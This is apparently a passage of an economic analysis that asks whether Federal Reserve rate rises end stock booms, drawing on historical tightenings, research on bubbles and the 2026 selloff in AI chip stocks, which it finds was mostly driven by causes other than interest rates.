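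McGeever (2023) had himself reported Blinder's results in *The Fed and a soft landing?*, an April 2023 column. He told readers that soft landings were less rare than they thought, and noted that Fed policy hadn't caused two of the five hard landings.

The three biggest increases in the table all led to deep recessions, but the Fed made them because inflation was out of control. Powell chose 1965, 1984 and 1994 as the soft landings to imitate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Has the Federal Reserve Achieved a Soft Landing in 2023?* (2023), inflation was already low in 1965 and 1994 and below 5% in 1984. Inflation was 4.2% in May 2026, so 1984 is the closest match of the three.

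The smallest tightening in the table was 1.75 percentage points. After the Fed's meeting in June 2026, traders expected the policy rate to rise by only about half a point in total. Past tightenings are therefore little guide to the effects of an increase as small as the one that worried investors that month, though the Fed often raised rates further than it first intended.

### Why it is hard to blame the Fed

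The Fed raises rates when a boom is far advanced, so its rate rises will tend to come shortly before recessions even if they do no harm. Suppose people are spending faster than companies can produce. Inflation picks up, the Fed raises rates, and a year later the economy shrinks. The rate rise may have caused the recession, but companies may have built too many factories during the boom and been about to cut back anyway.

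It is also possible to underestimate the effect of interest rates. If the Fed raised rates by exactly enough to offset every boom, output would stay steady while rates moved a great deal. A statistician comparing the two would wrongly conclude that interest rates have no effect.

Economists can agree on what happened before a recession and still disagree about its cause. In 1973 oil producers raised their prices sharply, inflation rose, the Fed tightened, and a recession followed. In *The Causes of American Business Cycles*, Temin blamed the oil producers, because resisting inflation is a central bank's normal job. He blamed the Fed only when it departed from its usual behavior. He reviewed research on 24 downturns between 1890 and 1990, traced about a quarter of them to American monetary causes, and found "no basis" for Dornbusch's charge. Of the seven recessions in the 40 years Dornbusch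 covered, Temin attributed one entirely to the Fed and one partly.

Christina Romer joked in reply that if the Fed usually halved the money supply whenever the American League won the World Series, then by Temin's rule baseball would be to blame for the resulting recession. She preferred to ask whether officials had a real choice. She argued that they did in 1974, because the economy was already shrinking and many people wanted lower rates. By that standard, monetary policy was one of the two main causes of nearly every postwar recession. She thought Dornbusch was right about the postwar period, but compared the Fed to a doctor giving a painful treatment rather than a murderer.

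The same disagreement would arise over the AI rally. If the war with Iran raised inflation, the Fed responded by raising rates and AI shares crashed, Temin would blame the war, while Romer would partly blame the Fed, since many officials in June 2026 thought it would be reasonable to leave rates alone.

### What the Fed's own records show

Romer and Romer (2023), in *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, tried to isolate the effects of Fed tightening by reading what officials said when they decided on it. They searched the minutes and transcripts of Fed meetings from 1946 to 2016 for times when officials thought output was about normal but inflation was too high, and chose to tighten knowing that people might lose their jobs. Because a change in output hadn't prompted these decisions, whatever happened to output afterward was more likely to be a result of the tightening.

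They found nine such decisions. On average, unemployment was 1.6 percentage points higher after 27 months than it would otherwise have been, and output was 4.4% lower after nine quarters. Leaving out any one decision hardly changed the estimates.

Comparing the Romers' dates with official recession dates gives Dornbusch considerable support. Six of the seven recessions that began in his 40 years came within two years after one of these decisions. The exception was the recession of 1973, which began before the decision of April 1974. The link is also doubtful for 1981, because the decision that May came only two months before the recession, and unemployment usually takes about five months to start rising.

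The Romers last found the Fed deciding to bring inflation down at the expense of jobs in December 1988. They found no such decision before the recessions of 2001 or 2008, even though the Fed had raised rates before both. Officials in those years were mostly trying to stop inflation from rising.

Eric Leeper (1997), in *Narrative and VAR approaches to monetary policy*, found that past economic data could predict the Romers' original list of dates, which suggests that the decisions were partly responses to the economy. The Romers later tentatively added July 2022 to the list and, in the method's first forecast, expected substantial damage to output in 2023 and 2024, but the economy grew by almost 3% in each of those years.

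### Four stock booms

The table shows what happened to share prices, using the Dow for 1928, the Nasdaq Composite for 1999 and the S&P 500 for the other two cases. For 1928 and 1929, the interest rate is the rate at which the New York Fed lent to banks, because the Fed did not yet steer the federal funds rate.

| Period | Rise in the rate | From first rise to market peak | Gain by the peak | What followed |
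|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–29 | 3.5% to 6% | 19 months | Almost 100% | −89% by July 1932 |
| 1994–95 | 3% to 6% | No lasting peak | None | −9% in two months, then +34% in 1995 |
| 1999–2000 | 4.75% to 6.5% | 8 months | 91% | −78% by October 2002 |
| 2004–07 | 1% to 5.25% | 39 months | 38% | −57% by March 2009 |

Three of the four booms ended in crashes, but an investor who sold at the first rate rise would have missed large gains each time. Bank of America's finding that shares usually peak six to 12 months after the first rise fits only one of the three crashes.

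#### 1929

The boom of the late 1920s best supports McGeever's argument, because the Fed was deliberately trying to restrain speculation. Many people bought shares with borrowed money, and the interest rate on such loans reached 20% one day in March 1929. Buyers kept borrowing because they expected to make more than that.

The New York Fed made its last rate increase on 9 August 1929, 25 days before the Dow peaked. The first increase came a year and a half before the peak, so the connection looks close only when measured from the last one. Industrial production had also begun to fall that summer.

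Economists still disagree about how much the Fed contributed to the recession of 1929. Temin attributed it to the fall in production and the stock market crash, which he treated as the bursting of a bubble. He acknowledged that other researchers blamed high interest rates and slow growth in the money supply, but he gave more weight to Romer's finding that money growth hadn't slowed much by historical standards.

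#### 1999 to 2000

The Fed began raising rates on 30 June 1999. Greenspan, still its chair, worried that rising share prices were encouraging people to spend more than the economy could produce.

| Date of increase | New policy rate | Nasdaq that day (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 1999 | 5.00% | 2,700 |
| 24 August 1999 | 5.25% | 2,800 |
| 16 November 1999 | 5.50% | 3,300 |
| 2 February 2000 | 5.75% | 4,100 |
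| 21 March 2000 | 6.00% | 4,700 |
| 16 May 2000 | 6.50% | 3,700 |

The Nasdaq peaked at 5,049 on 10 March 2000, after four Fed rate increases. It had nearly doubled since June 1999, while the ten-year Treasury yield had risen only about half a percentage point. The index's rise alongside yields suggests that higher yields were not the main influence on technology shares over those months.

Higher discount rates alone don't explain the crash either. When the Nasdaq hit bottom in October 2002, the ten-year yield was about 3.6%, more than two percentage points lower than before the Fed's first increase. Lower yields should have raised the value of distant profits, but investors no longer expected many of those profits.

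Other things went wrong in the spring of 2000. On 20 March the magazine *Barron's* reported that at least 51 of 207 internet companies were likely to run out of cash within a year. These companies paid their bills by selling shares, so they needed investors' enthusiasm more than low interest rates. Agreements that barred company insiders from selling their shares soon after a listing were also expiring. On 3 April a judge ruled that Microsoft had broken competition law.

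The Fed may still have helped end the boom, because higher rates slow the economy after a delay, and by late 2000 customers were buying less computer and telecom equipment. But rate cuts did not stop the fall in share prices, which suggests that high rates were not what was holding shares down. The Nasdaq jumped 14% on 3 January 2001, when the Fed made a surprise half-point cut. It then lost more than half its value by October 2002, even though the Fed had cut its rate to 1.75% by the end of 2001.

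#### 1994

The Fed raised its rate seven times between February 1994 and February 1995. Bond investors were unprepared, and the ten-year yield rose from under 6% to about 8% by November 1994. Under the steady-growth formula, a lasting increase of that size would cut the price of a share with a duration of 20 by roughly a third. But the S&P 500 fell only 9% and finished 1994 down 1.5%.

Earnings at S&P 500 companies grew by nearly a fifth in 1994 while share prices hardly moved, so shares became cheaper relative to earnings. The investors who lost most had borrowed to bet on bonds. One of them, Orange County in California, went bankrupt that December.

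The Fed stopped raising rates in February 1995 and began to cut them in July. By the end of the year the ten-year yield was back below 6% and the S&P 500 had gained 34%. The boom then ran for another four years.

The Fed's tightening in 1994 was six times as large as the one traders expected in June 2026, yet it only delayed the stock boom. That is some reason for optimism about AI shares, but the recovery came after yields had fallen again, so it doesn't show that shares can thrive for years at a much higher yield. Shares were also far cheaper in 1994, before the long rise of the late 1990s, so their prices depended less on investors' optimism.

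#### 2004 to 2007

The Fed made 17 quarter-point increases between June 2004 and June 2006. The S&P 500 peaked in October 2007, 15 months after the last increase and three weeks after the first rate cut. Blinder used a similar delay to argue that the tightening hadn't caused the recession.

Higher rates could have done harm slowly, however. Many homebuyers had mortgages whose interest rates rose after a few years. They had counted on refinancing first, but couldn't once house prices stopped rising. The losses spread through banks that had bought securities backed by those loans. This is a better model for the danger to indebted AI companies such as CoreWeave than a sudden fall in the value of distant profits. It also suggests that an investor watching only the stock market might see nothing wrong until long after the last rate rise.

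#### What four cases can prove

If rate rises had no effect on stock booms and each boom had an even chance of ending in a crash, there would still be a 31% chance that at least three out of four would crash. Such a result is therefore poor evidence that the Fed was responsible.

The evidence is weaker still because people study 1929, 2000 and 2007 for the size of the crashes, and pay less attention to rate rises that weren't followed by a crash. A fair test would also need booms during which the Fed left rates alone, but it rarely does that for long when the economy is growing quickly. The four cases do rule out the strongest version of the claim, that shares start falling soon after the Fed starts raising rates.

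### Can higher rates make a bubble bigger?

Economists define a bubble as the amount by which a share's price exceeds the present value of everything the company will pay its owners. Most central bankers and investors assume that higher interest rates shrink bubbles as well as that present value, by making safe bonds more attractive and speculation with borrowed money more expensive. On this view, a central bank worried about a boom should raise rates, a policy known as leaning against the wind.

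The Spanish economist Jordi Galí challenged this view in *Monetary Policy and Rational Asset Price Bubbles* (2014). A bubble pays no dividends, so people hold it only if they expect to sell it for more later. If they can earn 8% elsewhere, they must expect the bubble to grow by 8% a year. If the return elsewhere rises to 9%, they must expect it to grow by 9%. A higher interest rate therefore makes a surviving bubble grow faster:

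expected bubble next year = (1 + r) × bubble today

The ordinary part of the price still falls when rates rise, so the overall effect depends on how much of the price is bubble. If two shares each cost $100, their payments grow by 3% a year, and the required return rises permanently from 8% to 9%, the ordinary part of each price falls by a sixth.

| Share | Ordinary part | Bubble | Price just after the rise | Years until the price is higher than without the rise |
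|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ordinary value | $80 | $20 | $86.67 | 23 |
| Mostly bubble | $20 | $80 | $96.67 | 4 |

Both shares lose value at first, but within four years the second costs more than it would have if rates had stayed the same. A central bank that raised rates to hold its price down would therefore have pushed it up.

The example assumes that the bubble doesn't shrink on the day rates rise. Galí's equation doesn't determine whether it would, because it describes only how fast people expect a bubble to grow afterward. If the announcement frightens buyers, the bubble could lose half its value in an afternoon and then grow faster from that lower level.

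Galí and Luca Gambetti looked for the effect in *The Effects of Monetary Policy on Stock Market Bubbles* (2015), using quarterly US data from 1960 to 2011 and a statistical model whose estimates could change over time. They separated the rate changes that the state of the economy explained from the rest, then tracked share prices after the unexplained changes. In long stretches of the period, prices fell at first and then rose persistently. A growing bubble would produce that pattern, but ordinary theories of share prices don't predict it.

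This is compatible with Bernanke and Kuttner's finding that shares fall on the day of an unexpected rate rise, since Galí and Gambetti studied the years after a rise. It also resembles what happened in 1999. But the Fed often raises rates because it expects a strong economy. If the model left out some of what the Fed knew, it would treat some of those rate rises as unexplained, and the strong economy, rather than the rate rises, would then push share prices up.

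Other economists have questioned the theory. Jianjun Miao, Zhouxiang Shen and Pengfei Wang (2019) pointed out that Galí's model has more than one solution. When they chose one that people could plausibly learn from experience, raising rates in response to a growing bubble made it less volatile, as the conventional view holds. Franklin Allen, Gadi Barlevy and Douglas Gale (2017) argued that Galí had left out how higher rates draw money away from speculation. In their model, raising rates can shrink a bubble, including one financed with credit.

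There may never be enough data to decide between them. Galí and Gambetti had 52 years of figures, but those years contain only a few stock booms that economists widely regard as bubbles, the largest of them in the late 1990s.

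## Did the rate rises that followed end the rally?

Chip stocks lost more than a third of their value between June and early December 2026, but higher interest rates probably explain less than half of that loss. The SOX chip index peaked on 22 June, 12 weeks before the Fed raised its policy rate, and by 6 December the Fed had raised it only once. The index's worst day came after the midterm elections. On 4 December it fell 6.4% even though a weak jobs report had made further rate rises less likely.

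### One rise in three meetings

On 29 July the Fed left its rate at 3.50% to 3.75% by a vote of nine to three. Hammack, Kashkari and Logan, the regional presidents who had objected to the April statement, now wanted an immediate quarter-point rise. Traders had put the chance of a rise at about one in three, more uncertainty than is usual before a Fed decision, according to Axios' *Fed leaves rates steady, with internal dissent*. Warsh told reporters that the hold was "the beginning of the story, not the end of the story." He conceded that giving investors less guidance might have contributed to the recent jump in bond yields.

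Futures traders predicted the next rate move better than the experts did. According to the Federal Reserve's July minutes, traders had fully priced in a rise by September, while the typical respondent to the New York Fed's survey expected no change in 2026 or 2027.

On 16 September the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that all 12 voters had agreed to raise its interest rate range to 3.75% to 4.00%, the first increase since July 2023. Inflation by the Fed's preferred measure was about 3.6%, and Warsh said the summer's figures hadn't convinced him that it was truly improving. The *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) quotes him describing the decision as removing "a dose of accommodation". In other words, he thought the old rate had still been stimulating the economy.

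The Fed paused its rate rises on 28 October, six days before the midterms. The vote was ten to two, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026). Hammack dissented again in favor of a rise, and so did Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom President Trump had tried to fire.

Few people expected the pause to last. Reuters polled 93 economists between 30 November and 2 December, and all predicted a rise to between 4.00% and 4.25% at the 8–9 December meeting. International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026) reported that 52 of them expected at least one more after that. By 4 December futures implied a 95% chance of the December rise and two further rises in 2027, which would bring the rate to about 4.63%, compared with the 4.13% peak traders had expected after the June meeting. McGeever was therefore right to warn that rates would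 go up, and if anything his warning was too mild.

Long-term yields rose further than the policy rate. The ten-year Treasury yield was about 4.5% in mid-June. It rose 25 to 30 basis points by the July meeting and around 35 more by mid-September, which would put it near 5.1%. It was about 5% in late October and 5.02% on 4 December. Fed staff attributed most of the summer's increase to real rates, the part of yields that does the most harm to share prices.

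### Share prices from June to December

The table shows the Fed's decisions alongside the levels of the three indexes. The figures for 4 June are rounded because they were calculated from the next day's losses. A date in brackets means the level is from that nearby day. The SOX levels for July and September are mid-session readings from *费城半导体指数涨3%，报9916.56点* (2026), a report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻.

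| Date | Event | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | SOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Day before the jobs report | about 7,600 | about 26,700 | about 13,700 |
| 29 July | Fed holds, 9 to 3 | 7,316 | 24,443 | 12,025 (20 July) |
| 16 September | Fed raises its rate, 12 to 0 | – | – | 11,250 (15 September) |
| 6 October | S&P 500 reaches its high | about 7,800 | – | 12,716 (29 September) |
| 28 October | Fed holds, 10 to 2 | 7,689 (4 November) | 25,737 (4 November) | – |
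| 5 November | AI shares crash | 7,354 | 24,315 | 10,146 (13 November) |
| 4 December | AI shares fall again | 7,297 | 24,187 | 9,362 |

Anyone who sold on 4 June avoided a loss of about 4% on the S&P 500, 9% on the Nasdaq and 32% on the SOX. That is a good result, at least for those of McGeever's readers who owned chip stocks. But someone who bought the SOX at the start of 2026, when it stood at 7,083, was still up 32%.

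### The summer: higher yields, higher profits

By 29 July the Nasdaq was about 9% below its June record. The Fed's decision that afternoon does not explain the day's losses well, because traders had mostly expected it and shares regained some of their losses just after the announcement. Shares then fell in the final hour.

Reporters also named other causes. A Reuters story in Hong Kong's The Standard mentioned growing competition from China and worries that AI spending was using up the big companies' free cash flow. SK Hynix's quarterly profit had risen sixfold, but investors had hoped for more, and its shares fell 10%. Scripps News pointed to new tariffs and to renewed fighting in the Middle East, which had pushed Brent crude above $91 a barrel from as little as $72 earlier that month. Industrial shares fell 3.2% and technology shares 2.5%, so the sell-off was not limited to AI.

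Interest rates look more important over the whole period from mid-June to late July. In 2022 and 2023, the Nasdaq lost between 11% and 14% for each percentage point that the ten-year yield gained. At that rate, a rise of 25 to 30 basis points in the yield would lower the index by 3% or 4%, somewhat less than half of its loss over the period.

Valuations also fell by roughly the amount theory predicts. The S&P 500 traded at about 21 times expected profits at the end of May and about 20 times in late July, a drop of around 5%. A share with a duration of 20 would lose about 5% if its discount rate rose permanently by 27 basis points. This match is weak evidence that higher rates caused the drop, because the war and doubts about AI spending were also pushing valuations down.

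Fast-growing profits made up for the damage from higher rates. Analysts expected second-quarter earnings at S&P 500 companies to be 40% higher than a year earlier. Between the July meeting and mid-September, yields climbed another third of a point, but share prices still edged up, and the companies that benefit directly from the AI build-out did better than the rest. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee September 15–16, 2026* (2026) attributed all of the year's gain in share prices to actual and expected earnings, because price-to-earnings ratios had fallen. This matched what Merrill's strategists had argued in June, that yields can rise without ending a rally if profits rise faster.

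The September rate rise did no visible harm to the rally. The SOX gained 13% between 15 and 29 September, although part of that was a rebound from a slump on 14 September. Traders had been nearly sure that a rise was coming, so the announcement gave them little reason to sell. Three weeks later the S&P 500 reached its high, about 3% above its level of 4 June. By then the ten-year yield was around 5%, the level that Krishna of Barclays had named as the clearer threshold for trouble.

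Four months after his column, McGeever looked wrong about the market as a whole but less wrong about chipmakers. Even after its rebound, the SOX was still 13% below its June record at the end of September.

### The autumn: four causes, and not much about rates

The largest falls came later, and the table below includes 29 July for comparison.

| Day | Loss | News about interest rates | Other news that day |
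|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Nasdaq 1.7% | Fed held, but three officials wanted a rise | AI spending, SK Hynix's profit, oil, tariffs |
| 30 October | SOX more than 7% during the session | Fed had held two days earlier | Intel's shares fell 28% |
| 5 November | SOX 12.3% | None reported | Fear of limits on data centers after the midterms |
| 4 December | SOX 6.4% | Weak jobs report made further rises less likely | OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia's troubles |

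On 30 October chip stocks slumped and Intel lost more than a quarter of its value, according to a headline listed with 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体板块集体重挫 SOX指数跌7%* (2026). No plausible change in interest rates could cause a single company's shares to fall that far in a day, and the Fed had just decided not to raise rates.

The crash of 5 November was worse than that of 5 June. The S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq 5.5%. Democrats had won both houses of Congress two days earlier, and investors feared that they would restrict data center construction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026). Jay Hatfield, who runs the investment firm Infrastructure Capital Advisors, called the crash "a true panic" and said it was entirely about chip stocks and a possible slowdown in AI.

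The election explanation also has a weakness. Americans voted on Tuesday and the crash came on Thursday, and two days is a long time for markets to react to such big news. Ehsan (2026) noted in *Tech Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020* that Nasdaq 100 companies lost $2.3 trillion although nobody had announced bad news. As in June, some people probably sold because they saw others selling. But none of this makes interest rates a better explanation.

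The following day, the government reported that employers had added 165,000 jobs in October, and traders put the chance of a December rate rise at about 78%. A strong jobs report in June had preceded a collapse in AI shares, but this time the Nasdaq 100 gained almost 2%, according to market figures published with *Kevin Warsh's Expected Rate Hike Is a Warning to Retirees* (Liverance, 2026). Many of the buyers were presumably picking up shares that had become much cheaper overnight, so the gain shows only that the prospect of a rate rise didn't keep them away, not that they welcomed it.

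At least one November fall in stocks followed news about rates. When October's consumer price figures were higher than expected, a December rate rise became almost certain and stocks fell, according to a headline in International Business Times. Wholesale inflation reached 6.5%, a four-year high, and some Fed officials began to talk about raising the rate by more than the usual quarter point.

Chip stocks then became extremely volatile. The SOX lost 10.7% on 20 November and 7.9% on 24 November, yet it finished the week of 24 November up 9% because it gained nearly 19% over that week's three other sessions. KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026) reported that the week was Wall Street's best in more than a year. The ten-year yield was close to 5% both in late October and at the start of December, so bond yields don't obviously explain these swings.

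McGeever had counted new share listings among the signs of excess, but Reuters, Xinhua and the Associated Press didn't name them among the main causes of the falls in July, November and December. Anthropic's newly listed shares closed at a record on 1 December, when the ten-year yield was above 5%. A company with a short trading history can set a record more easily. Still, Anthropic's value depends on distant profits more than almost any other large company's, so its shares should have been among the first to fall if yields were driving the market.

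### Two jobs reports, six months apart

The fall of 4 December is useful to compare with the one that started the argument because the jobs surprises were almost the same size but in opposite directions. Employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, when economists expected 85,000. In November they cut 6,000, when economists again expected a gain of about 85,000.

Bonds reacted as one would expect. The ten-year yield rose 5.5 basis points on 5 June and fell 6 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Traders also went from expecting three rate rises in 2027 to expecting two. Yet the SOX lost 6.4% and Nvidia 7.8% that day, which suggests that fear of higher rates was not the main thing weighing on AI shares.

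Two pieces of company news caused the fall in AI stocks. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. It had not grown in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. If OpenAI can't increase its sales, it will struggle to pay for the data centers it has ordered, and chipmakers will lose business. Nvidia was late with its quarterly report, and senators had just questioned Jensen Huang about advanced chips that had ended up in China.

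Shares that depend on interest rates did better that day. The homebuilder D.R. Horton gained 1.9% on the prospect of cheaper mortgages, and more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Investors evidently noticed the good news about rates but thought other news mattered more for AI.

### How much of the loss rates can explain

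The path of the ten-year yield allows a rough estimate for the whole half-year, because nearly all of its increase came before October.

In 2022 the SOX lost 36% while the yield rose by 2.4 percentage points, a loss of 15% for each point. That ratio exaggerates the effect of rates, since chipmakers had other problems that year. At that ratio, the rise of about 0.6 points between mid-June and mid-September 2026 would mean a loss of 9%. The SOX fell 23% between its record on 22 June and 15 September, so higher yields could explain at most about two fifths of the fall.

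The index fell another 26% from 29 September to 4 December, while the yield ended roughly where it had started. Rates therefore explain almost none of the second fall by this method.

Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, put the total loss from the June record at about 36%. By this method, yields account for no more than 9 points of that loss, so about three quarters of it must have other causes. The comparison between 5 June and 17 June gave the same proportion, though both estimates rest on simple ratios and could be wrong in the same direction.

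One decent reply in McGeever's defence is that rate rises work slowly. They raise the cost of new loans long before they stop a company from building, and the companies that rely most on lenders did suffer in the autumn. On 4 December CoreWeave's shares fell 12%, and Oracle's fell to their lowest price in more than three years. Yet credit spreads on the hyperscalers' AI debt were already wide before the September rate rise. The minutes of the Federal Reserve's September meeting attributed this to the large volume of new debt and its relatively long duration.

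The other reply is that high yields make expensive shares more vulnerable, so an election or a disappointing sales figure does more harm than it would have in 2021. This is harder to dismiss, because the SOX's losses don't show how investors would have taken the news about OpenAI if safe bonds had been paying 2% instead of 5%.

Investors sold in the autumn because they doubted that sales like Nvidia's would last. Actual profits can't account for the losses. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter that ended in October was 103% higher than a year earlier, and the company forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026).

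### The Fed put

Interest rates can also affect a falling market through what investors expect the Fed to do next. Investors use the phrase "Fed put" for the belief that the Fed will cut rates whenever share prices drop badly. A put is a contract that lets its owner sell a share at an agreed price, however far the market falls, and the rate cuts would give shareholders similar protection for free.

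Suppose investors see a 20% chance of an AI slump that would cut share prices by 30%. The expected loss is 6%. If they trust the Fed to step in and limit the fall to 15%, the expected loss is 3%. If they then lose that trust, share prices should fall by about 3%, even if interest rates haven't changed.

The belief has some historical support. Irwin (2026), in *What a wobbling stock market means for Fed rate hikes*, an Axios article of 30 November, listed 2001, 2007, 2016 and 2019 as years in which trouble in the markets led the Fed toward easier policy. Fed officials dislike the idea that they exist to bail out investors, and their legal goals don't include share prices. But a falling market can be an early sign of a recession, as it was in 2000, and in that case a rate cut serves the Fed's goals as well as helping shareholders.

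High inflation changed this in 2026. In 2016 and 2019 inflation was below the Fed's 2% target, so the Fed could keep policy loose without risking high inflation. By November 2026 inflation had been above target for nearly six years and had picked up again. Irwin thought that even officials who suspected the AI boom might fade in 2027 had little room to act on that suspicion. He thought the Fed could have waited if it hadn't cut rates three times in 2025 and then resisted raising them in the summer of 2026.

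Tim Duy, chief US economist at the research firm SGH Macro Advisors, expected inflation to stay above target. If it did, he thought the market's losses would have to become "considerably more severe" to prevent rate rises in January and March. When he said this, the SOX had recently fallen by more than a tenth in a single day for the second time that month.

Some economists saw a benefit in lower share prices. Diane Swonk of KPMG said they could cool inflation among the richest households. On that view, a moderate fall would help the Fed control inflation, so the Fed would have no reason to stop it.

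Liverance found that since 2000 the Fed had raised rates 14 times when the S&P 500 was at least 5% below its high of the previous year, and that the index was higher a year later in 12 cases. The two exceptions were the first two rises of 2022, the last time the Fed was fighting high inflation. The 14 cases are far from independent, however, because they belong to only a few rounds of tightening. On 4 December 2026 the S&P 500 was between 6% and 7% below its October high, so a rise the following week would add a fifteenth case, which would resemble the 2022 cases more than the others.

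November's job losses could partly restore the Fed put. If hiring keeps weakening, the Fed will again have a reason to cut rates that is unrelated to share prices. James Knightley, chief international economist at the bank ING, also saw little in the wage figures for the Fed to worry about. A deep enough slump in AI would also lower inflation. The Fed might then rescue the market, but only after shareholders had taken most of the loss.
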